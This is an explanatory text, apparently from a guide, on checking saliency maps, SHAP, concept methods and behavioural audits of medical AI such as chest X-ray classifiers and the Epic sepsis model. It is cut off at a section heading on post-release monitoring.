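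Grad-CAM, the method in most of the chest X-ray studies below, works on the units of the last convolutional layer. Let Aₖ(u, v) be the activation of unit k at location (u, v). The method averages the gradient of the score with respect to that unit over all locations and uses the result, αₖ, as the unit's weight:

L(u, v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v) )

Suppose α is 2 for unit 212 and −1 for unit 40. In the lower right lung, unit 212 has an activation of 3 and unit 40 has one of 1, so the heatmap value is 6 − 1 = 5. Over the heart, the activations are 0 and 2, the sum is −2, and ReLU sets it to zero. The heatmap therefore leaves out the area that counted against pneumonia. It also merges the two units into one number at each location, so the colour of the lung patch doesn't show which unit produced it, or whether that unit responds to consolidation or to tumours.

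Many image networks average each unit over the whole image and then apply one layer of weights. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, for these networks, the heatmap values before the ReLU step always add up to the score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. The heatmap shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it can't be used to check the score independently because both come from the same activations and weights.

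### Randomizing the network's weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which forced it to memorise the answers. If a heatmap stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

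Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were randomized. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, so a person looking at the picture could have thought the explanation was intact.

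Later work found limits to the randomization test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it has nothing in common with any other map. They also showed that when connections bypass a layer, randomizing that layer can leave much of the network's output unchanged, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar. When they covered parts of the image to see which ones mattered, guided backpropagation did better than several methods that beat it in the randomization test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on specially designed tasks. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the test and question a method that fails, but shouldn't use the scores to choose between methods.

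### Heatmaps and radiologists' marks

Researchers more often check whether a heatmap covers the region a radiologist would mark. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight heatmap methods on X-rays of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pneumonia. They treated each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

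| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marked regions in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI located either condition significantly better than the average map, which is identical for every patient. But XRAI failed the randomization test, so the heatmaps that located disease best were also among those that depended least on what the network had learned. For two other methods, an untrained network located pneumonia better than the trained one. Every method failed at least one of the study's four tests, two of which compared heatmaps from separately trained networks. On a similarity scale where identical maps score 1, pneumothorax heatmaps from two networks of the same design scored between 0.176 and 0.643, depending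 on the method, compared with 0.976 for networks trained to locate the finding.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) added a comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the same findings to show how far experts agree. The preprint reports that Grad-CAM, the best of seven methods, overlapped with the reference outlines 26.6% less than the second group did on average. Its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often. The gap was widest for lung lesions and other small or irregular findings. For consolidation, however, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists', so an average over findings may be a poor guide to a product that detects only one.

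The network in that study recognised medical devices such as tubes with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues point out that comparing a heatmap with an outline can't distinguish between these explanations.

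Good overlap can also come from anatomy alone, because the heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the hottest area of each heatmap, then moved it to a random position or the centre of the image without changing its size. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position was right every time under a lenient measure of overlap. Grad-CAM and a close relative beat the best of these controls on only two to four of seven other findings in one collection, and two of eight in another. Radiologists beat the controls on four to seven. A manufacturer that reports overlap should therefore also report the score of a misplaced box of the same size.

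### Whether heatmaps expose wrong answers

A file may contain evidence like that in *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a chest X-ray classifier. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. All 100 came from X-rays the network classified correctly. The review therefore can't show whether the heatmaps look different when the network is wrong, and a clinician who uses a heatmap as a safeguard relies on that difference.

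Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they divided the share of the heatmap's heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the ratio is 1.5. They then measured how well this ratio separated correct reports from false alarms. For one network, DenseNet-121, the table compares the ratio's AUROC with that of the network's confidence, defined as how far its score was from the alert threshold.

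| Hospital | False alarms among reported findings | AUROC of heatmap | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the first two hospitals, the heatmap did no better than chance. The researchers also built an error detector from confidence measures at the NIH and added the heatmap number to it. This did not meaningfully raise the AUROC at any hospital, and the data rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi it made the DenseNet detector worse. At the NIH, false alarms had slightly more concentrated heatmaps than correct reports of similar confidence, but the reverse was true in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital was backwards at the other. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change between the hospitals.

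The result covers only one way of summarising a heatmap. A heatmap centred on the wrong lung would score as well as one centred on the right spot, though a radiologist might notice the difference. Chapagai and colleagues did not test heatmaps with readers. Still, a confident false alarm requires strong evidence, and in these networks that evidence usually came from inside the chest, as it did for correct reports.

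For models that give written answers to questions about an image, a more basic problem is that heatmaps may not show which parts of the image affect the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered an X-ray with grey patches one at a time, recorded how far each patch shifted the answer, and compared the results with the model's attention heatmap. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between a region's attention and its effect on the answer was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, and on a second dataset it was close to zero. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a heatmap of its attention would mark regions of an image it barely used.

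The covering test was essential here because a reviewer who checked only location would have preferred the MedGemma heatmaps to those of the study's positive control, an ordinary X-ray classifier. The brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in up to 51% of cases for the best MedGemma heatmaps, compared with 37.5% for the classifier.

Shortcuts that the reviewer doesn't already suspect are the hardest to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on cues planted in the data and checked whether explanations exposed them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background rather than a distinct object. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use. *Explainer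 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and argues that some may detect unknown cues. The shortcut in the portable X-ray example would be difficult to detect under either view, because the look of a portable image is spread over the whole picture, so a heatmap has no single place to mark.

### SHAP and correlated inputs

For a model that uses laboratory results, the explanation is usually a list of how much each input variable contributed. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives an invented example in which a prediction of kidney failure comes with "25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine levels". That list comes from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the patient's data. SHAP, the other common method, calculates Shapley values as described earlier for hidden units, but reveals input variables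 in every possible order instead of restoring units.

A network can't run with a variable missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the outputs. It can draw those values from all patients, or only from patients who match on the variables that aren't missing. The two methods give different importance scores when inputs are correlated.

Suppose network A calculates its logit as 3 × (raised lactate), and network B as 1.5 × (raised lactate) + 1.5 × (low bicarbonate). Each abnormality is present in half of the patients, and 90% of patients with one also have the other. A patient with both has a logit of 3 in either network. The average logit is 1.5, so SHAP divides the remaining 1.5 between the two variables.

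With matched patients, raised lactate is 90% likely once low bicarbonate is revealed, so revealing bicarbonate first raises network A's expected logit from 1.5 to 2.7. Bicarbonate gets 1.2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, an average of 0.6. Lactate gets 1.5 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, an average of 0.9.

| Network | Values drawn from | Lactate | Bicarbonate |
|---|---|---|---|
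| A, uses lactate only | All patients | 1.5 | 0 |
| A, uses lactate only | Matched patients | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B, uses both | All patients | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B, uses both | Matched patients | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second row gives bicarbonate 40% of the credit, although changing it would never change network A's output, so a reviewer who read the score as an effect would be wrong. Drawing from all patients avoids this error but tests the network on unusual patients. When the method reveals lactate first, half of its draws combine raised lactate with normal bicarbonate, a combination that only 5% of real patients have. Drawing from all patients can also hide a dependence that matters for fairness. If a model ignores ethnicity but uses a closely related postcode, ethnicity gets a score of zero.

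A SHAP score, like the effect of an ablation, depends on which patients supply the replacement values. A file that contains SHAP scores should therefore state where the replacement values came from and how the method drew them. To support a claim that the model uses a variable, the manufacturer should also change that variable directly in realistic cases and report how the output changes.

### Testing for a named concept

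Clinicians think in findings instead of pixels, and concept methods try to explain a model in those terms. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known one, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in 2018. The analyst collects X-rays that show consolidation and a random set, records the activations of one hidden layer for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the consolidated images. For each patient, the analyst then calculates how fast the pneumonia score s rises as the layer's activations h move along v:

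S(x) = ∇ₕs · v

The TCAV score is the share of pneumonia patients for whom S(x) is positive. If 150 of 200 have a positive value, the score is 0.75. The analyst repeats the procedure with vectors from random sets of images, because a score of 0.75 means little if those vectors often reach it too.

TCAV tests something closer to the claim about unit 212 than a heatmap does, because it checks whether a direction in a hidden layer matches a label and whether it influences the output. But the score uses only the sign of the influence. It would be 0.75 whether consolidation moved the logit by 2 or by 0.002, so the reviewer also needs the sizes. Bias in the examples can also affect the vector. If most of the consolidated images came from portable machines, v may partly represent the machine. TCAV can also test only concepts that someone has thought of, which may be why Adebayo and colleagues found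 concept activation methods as ineffective as the others at detecting unknown shortcuts.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first reads the image and scores each named finding, or concept, and the second, often a simple weighted sum, calculates the prediction from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues described such a model in 2020 for grading arthritis in knee X-rays. A clinician can see which findings led to the grade and correct a wrong one, and the model then recalculates the grade. Training requires images labelled with each concept, so labelling errors like those in the public chest X-ray collections would pass into the concept scores.

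Its main weakness is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose a model gives consolidated lungs a consolidation score of 0.90 on standing X-rays and 0.99 on portable ones, and calculates the logit for pneumonia as 40 × score − 37. A clinician would read both scores as "consolidation present", but the logit is −1 for the standing patient and 2.6 for the portable one, which gives risks of 27% and 93%. The model is using the type of X-ray as a shortcut, encoded in the consolidation score. When both parts of the network are trained together, this kind of coding lowers the loss whenever the named concepts leave out information that helps to predict the outcome.

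Leakage also makes corrections unsafe. If a clinician confirms the finding for the standing patient by setting the score to 1, the predicted risk jumps from 27% to 95%, although the clinician has only agreed with the screen. A reviewer can look for leakage by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and measuring performance again. A large drop means the model was using the decimals, either for legitimate degrees of certainty or for something else. To tell which, the reviewer can check whether the decimals predict the type of machine among patients who all have the same finding. The reviewer can't detect leakage from the weights of the second part, which the manufacturer will probably present as the explanation.

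Named concepts may also affect the output less than the design suggests. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, changing the hazard concepts in a model built this way did no better than changing random concepts.

### Experiments with clinicians

Manufacturers often justify an explanation by saying it lets clinicians notice when the model is wrong. The largest direct test of this claim is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions either alone or with image-based explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. Half of the predictions came from a standard model and half from one the researchers had deliberately biased.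 Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't prove that explanations are useless, since a recovery of more than half the loss would still fit the data. But even at the top of the interval, clinicians would be less accurate than they were without the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The participants worked through written cases in a survey, and specialists who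 read X-rays all day might do better.

Studies of specialists have also found small benefits. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), radiologists read X-rays with a model's prediction, first without a heatmap and then with one. Their sensitivity rose from 64% to 65%, and their specificity stayed at 84%. Grad-CAM heatmaps brought no improvement. A method designed for the model's architecture raised sensitivity from 61% to 64%, or three more correct readings out of 135. Radiologists also rated that method's heatmaps useful for 45% of the model's wrong predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a difference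 that chance could explain.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and read about 25% faster, but the study's design leaves the heatmap's contribution unclear. The radiologists read every scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so the second reading also benefited from having seen the scan before. They also never read the scans with only the model's prediction, which might have helped just as much.

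Evaluators need to measure whether an explanation helps clinicians rather than rely on clinicians' own reports. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated cases. A model's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a list of important variables didn't increase its influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the list was were unrelated to whether it had changed their prescriptions.

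A manufacturer can test for blind trust by showing clinicians some false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test of a dosing model. The researchers shuffled the variables and their contributions so that the explanation no longer made sense, then asked doctors to choose a dose without telling them about the shuffling. If doctors are as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the real ones are reassuring them without giving them useful information.

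### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models built to be readable instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched the network for every patient would be as complicated as the network, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients, and nobody knows which. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. With a short scoring rule, the reviewer can examine the actual calculation and doesn't need any of the tests in this section.

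The best reply is that pixels are not meaningful variables, so a short rule can't classify an X-ray. Grote accepts this as an objection to simple models but defends a moderate version of Rudin's proposal, in which a deep network contains readable parts. The example is a mammography network by Barnett and colleagues that compares a new image with earlier cases, as a radiologist might. Such a network still computes similarity from its hidden activations, and it may match two masses by their brightness instead of their edges. The readable part therefore needs the same tests of label and effect as unit 212, although the designer has at least specified what it is supposed to do.

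In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to relying on post-hoc explanations for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. Clinicians have to guess, and people tend to assume that the model used the features they would have looked for themselves. The article recommends thorough validation instead, which the next section discusses.

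Supporters of explanation can rightly answer that validation describes patients on average, while a clinician has to decide whether to trust the model about a particular patient. Chapagai and colleagues found that the model's confidence met part of that need better than its heatmaps did. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet's reports with the highest confidence reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50%.

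The case for explanation is stronger when the users are developers and auditors, who can examine many patients and check what they find. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to the safety documents that England's health service already requires. Lists of the most influential variables would go into the hazard log, explanations of single cases would support validation, and regular monitoring would show whether explanations change after release. Gigiu illustrates the scheme only with a simulated sepsis model, so the scheme hasn't yet been shown to catch a real hazard.

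Chapagai and colleagues' results support the monitoring proposal only in part. Heatmaps changed between hospitals, so a monitor could detect a difference. But the direction of the change depended on the finding and the network, and it didn't show whether the predictions had become less reliable.

Supporters have a better example in a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images from their original sources but worse on images from elsewhere, and the researchers used heatmaps and altered images to find out why. As Grote recounts, many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A reviewer can also use heatmaps to find suspected shortcuts and then test them on new patients. But a reviewer shouldn't accept a plausible heatmap as evidence that the model uses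 no shortcuts.

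## Testing the software's behaviour without reading its units

A reviewer who can run the chest X-ray product on chosen patients but can't see its activations can still learn whether it works at other hospitals, which patients it fails, and whether a marker at the edge of the film changes the pneumonia score. These tests need only inputs, outputs and correct diagnoses, so a hospital can run many of them itself.

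*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for such tests. The auditors first state what the software is for and how it should affect care. They then map how data reach the model and what clinicians do with the output, and list what could go wrong at each step. They score each possible failure for severity and frequency, and sometimes for how hard it is to detect. In the example audit, of a hip fracture detector, the highest severity score meant possible injury or death, and the highest frequency score meant several times a day. The auditors use the combined scores to decide what to test first, but Liu and colleagues warn against using them as a measure of safety. After collecting the documents, data and earlier results, the auditors test the software and decide whether its use should continue, change or stop.

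Liu and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because the same process is likely to fail later. A behavioural audit must therefore look for shortcuts too, because counting wrong answers can miss them.

### Checking the data for leakage

Data leakage occurs when test data contain clues to the answer that the model won't have, or can't rely on, in real use. It can make every later result look better than it should, so an auditor should check for it first. In the simplest case, X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and test data. The two images show the same ribs and often the same diagnosis, so a network can score well by recognising the patient. Dividing the data by patient instead of by image prevents this.

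Leakage can also come from how researchers assembled the data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), the preprint of the study mentioned in the previous section, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the way other teams had trained COVID-19 networks. They took 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 with COVID-19 from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the film, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

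An auditor can look for this problem before testing the product. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found that both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but that neither was in three collections curated by medical professionals. Finding no shortcut this way rules out only the properties that the networks were built to detect.

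With health records, the problem is often timing. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of a record system that many American hospitals use, and it updates its estimate of each patient's sepsis risk several times an hour. It is one of the most closely examined clinical models in use, though it isn't a neural network and so has no hidden units. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how well it ranked 77,000 hospital patients by risk when researchers counted only some of its predictions.

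| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Clinicians order a blood culture, which tests for infection, when somebody already suspects sepsis. The researchers think the model was using signs of that suspicion in the record. The first row describes a model that detects sepsis after clinicians have begun to act, and the last describes the early warning hospitals wanted. An auditor of any model that uses health records should therefore check when each input became available and discard predictions made after the clinician knew or suspected the answer.

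### Validation at outside sites

The next test is to run the unchanged product on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, did this by testing the hip fracture detector on 81 X-rays from Stanford. They had trained the network on 45,786 X-rays from a hospital in Adelaide. On 400 new X-rays from that hospital, half of them with fractures, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

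| Measure | Adelaide | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% |

The AUROC barely changed, but at Stanford the detector missed 10 of 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this miss rate would make it clinically unusable there. The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If images from a new hospital halved every score, the order would stay the same, but a fracture that would have scored 0.9 would score 0.45 and fall below the detector's threshold of 0.62.

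Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity at Stanford to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. The team chose that threshold using the same 81 images, so it might work less well on new images. A hospital can fix the fault only if it knows about it, and a report that gave only the AUROC would not have shown it.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the Epic model when outside researchers published a large test of it in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Alerts on the same number of stays chosen at random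 would have caught 18% of the cases. The model caught 33%, which is better than chance but far below what a hospital would expect of a warning system.

The developer and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis begins. An auditor comparing two AUROCs therefore needs to know how each team decided which patients had sepsis and when it began.

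Epic later replaced the model and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study was not the only reason for the change. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat version 1 at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a setting that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

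Even on the same patients, measured performance depends on what counts as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 in 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when the analysis used each patient's highest score. It fell to 0.62 when the analysis checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the second analysis is closer to what happens on a ward. These hospitals used the version that Epic had not adjusted to local data, which may also have lowered its performance.

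### Errors by subgroup, and how many patients a test needs

An auditor should next break the results down by age, sex, ethnicity, site and equipment, at the threshold clinicians will use. Tuttle and colleagues' results by age show why the threshold matters.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
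| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |
| All patients | 1,049 | 62% | 88% | 0.86 |

The model had its highest AUROC among the youngest patients, but at the threshold the researchers used, it missed 35 of the 54 who had sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught more cases but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Results for men and women were almost the same, so an auditor who checked only sex would have missed these differences between age groups.

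Subgroups are small, so their results need confidence intervals. Let p be the measured sensitivity, n the number of patients with the condition and z = 1.96. A standard 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the chest X-ray product detects 24 of 28 pneumonias, its sensitivity is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 94%. If it detects 240 of 280, the sensitivity is still 86% but the interval is about 81% to 89%. Ten times as many patients make the interval roughly three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

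If the product detects 24 of 28 pneumonias, a reviewer may conclude that it finds well over half of them, but not whether it meets a required sensitivity of 80%. It might miss anywhere from 6 to 31 in every 100 patients with pneumonia, so the reviewer should ask for more cases. If it detects 240 of 280, it probably misses between 11 and 19 in 100. That result supports a requirement of 80% and contradicts an advertised sensitivity of 90%, which the smaller test could not have contradicted.

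The narrower interval describes all 280 patients together, but sensitivity may differ between subgroups. Suppose 28 of the patients are children, and the product detects pneumonia in only 18 of them, compared with 222 of 252 adults. The sensitivity is 64% for children (interval 46% to 79%) and 88% for adults (84% to 92%), while the total is still 240 of 280. The narrower interval also accounts only for random variation in which patients the manufacturer sampled. If all 280 came from one hospital, it doesn't account for the effect of a different scanner.

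If an auditor checks 20 subgroups, the software may appear to perform poorly in one or two by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bad subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a new, larger sample. A good result in a tiny subgroup deserves the same caution.

### Looking for hidden subtypes

Some clinically important groups are not labelled in the data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a pneumothorax detection model whose AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without one. A chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did better on patients who already had a diagnosis than on those who still needed one. Nobody had recorded which images contained a drain, so researchers had to label them before they could measure the difference.

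One way to find such groups is for a clinician to list the subtypes that matter before the test, so that the team can label the images accordingly. For the hip fracture detector, a radiologist listed fracture types by location and by how far the broken bone had moved. The network did well on nearly all of them. Its lowest AUROC was 0.964, for subtle fractures, though there were only nine of these.

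The second way is to read through the errors and look for something they share. The detector made ten errors on the 400 Adelaide images, an error rate of 2.5%. A radiologist noticed that abnormal bones, such as those distorted by Paget's disease, kept appearing among them. The team then searched all 400 images for such bones, because searching only the errors would have given an error rate of 100%. They found six cases, and the detector was wrong on three.

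The 95% interval for three of six runs from about 19% to 81%, which is imprecise but well above 2.5%. It is somewhat too favourable to the finding because the team picked this group for its errors, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the result as exploratory for that reason. In their account of the same audit, Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring these patients and, if new cases confirm the fault, excluding them from the product's intended use. They add that routing some patients away from the software could create a two-tier service.

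The review of errors showed that the network had missed a badly displaced fracture, which the team considered easy for a person to see. The subgroup figures could not show this. The AUROC for fractures with moderate and severe displacement was 1.000 in both groups, which means that these fractures scored higher than almost every normal hip, but any of them could still fall below the alert threshold.

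### Changing one thing in the input

Comparing groups of patients can't always show which difference between them affects the score. To find out, an auditor can change one thing in an input and run the model again. In Ahsan and Wallace's language model study, for instance, changing a patient's stated race was enough to reveal bias.

DeGrave and colleagues used this method after their COVID-19 networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps had highlighted the shoulders and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and separately moved the shoulders in a COVID-free image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images. As a control, they made 1,000 changes of the same size using random patches. The table gives the shift in the logit,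 and the last column follows from the p-values they reported.

| Change | Shift in logit | Random patches with a larger shift |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the negative image added to the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Letters from the positive image added to the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A shift of +6.57 would raise a predicted risk from 1% to 88%, although the patient's lungs had not changed. Each row comes from one image or one pair, so the table shows that these cues can change a diagnosis but not how often they do. To measure how often, an auditor would repeat the swap on several hundred patients and count how many of their predicted risks cross the alert threshold.

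The researchers also tested other reasons for the poor results elsewhere. Simpler networks did no better, and the results did not improve when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist thought showed COVID-19. A second set of networks, trained on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, failed in a similar way. This makes shortcuts a more likely explanation than a chance mismatch between the hospitals.

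*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19 a year into the pandemic. The paper identifies shortcuts as a major reason and describes a free tool that checks large X-ray collections for problems before training.

Some cues, such as the look of a portable X-ray, are hard to edit. An auditor can instead choose real patients so that the cue no longer predicts the disease, for example by including the same share of portable images among patients with and without pneumonia. If the AUROC is clearly lower on this matched set than on an ordinary one, the model was probably relying on the type of X-ray or something correlated with it. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) traced a network's predictions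 to facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, so hip fracture models need such a check too.

### Generated images and physicians' judgement

Swapping markers works only for markers that somebody already suspects. A generative model can produce changes that nobody had thought of. It alters an image gradually until the classifier's output changes, while keeping the rest of the image as close to the original as possible. The result is called a counterfactual image, and a specialist compares it with the original and describes the differences.

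*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) applied this method to classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. The generator produced versions of each picture that a classifier scored as more or less likely to be melanoma, and dermatologists described the differences. The classifiers responded partly to patterns of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, and partly to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) explains that the dermatologists also judged which factors were clinically significant. A computer scientist might not know whether a change in texture matters, though without the generated pictures the dermatologists might not have thought to test colour balance.

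The main difficulty is that the generator is also a trained network. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a change in the image may reflect what the generator has learned about typical images instead of what the classifier responds to. If most melanomas in the generator's training data appear on pale skin, it may lighten the skin whenever it adds signs of melanoma, even if the classifier ignores skin colour. Realistic images do not rule this out. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones, but this does not show that the generator has identified what the classifier responds to.

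An auditor can check each suggestion separately. If the dermatologists report that both pigment and colour balance changed, the auditor can alter only the colour balance of the original photograph and run the classifier again. This check needs no access to the model's interior, but producing the images may, because many generators use the classifier's gradients to guide changes to the picture.

### Monitoring after release

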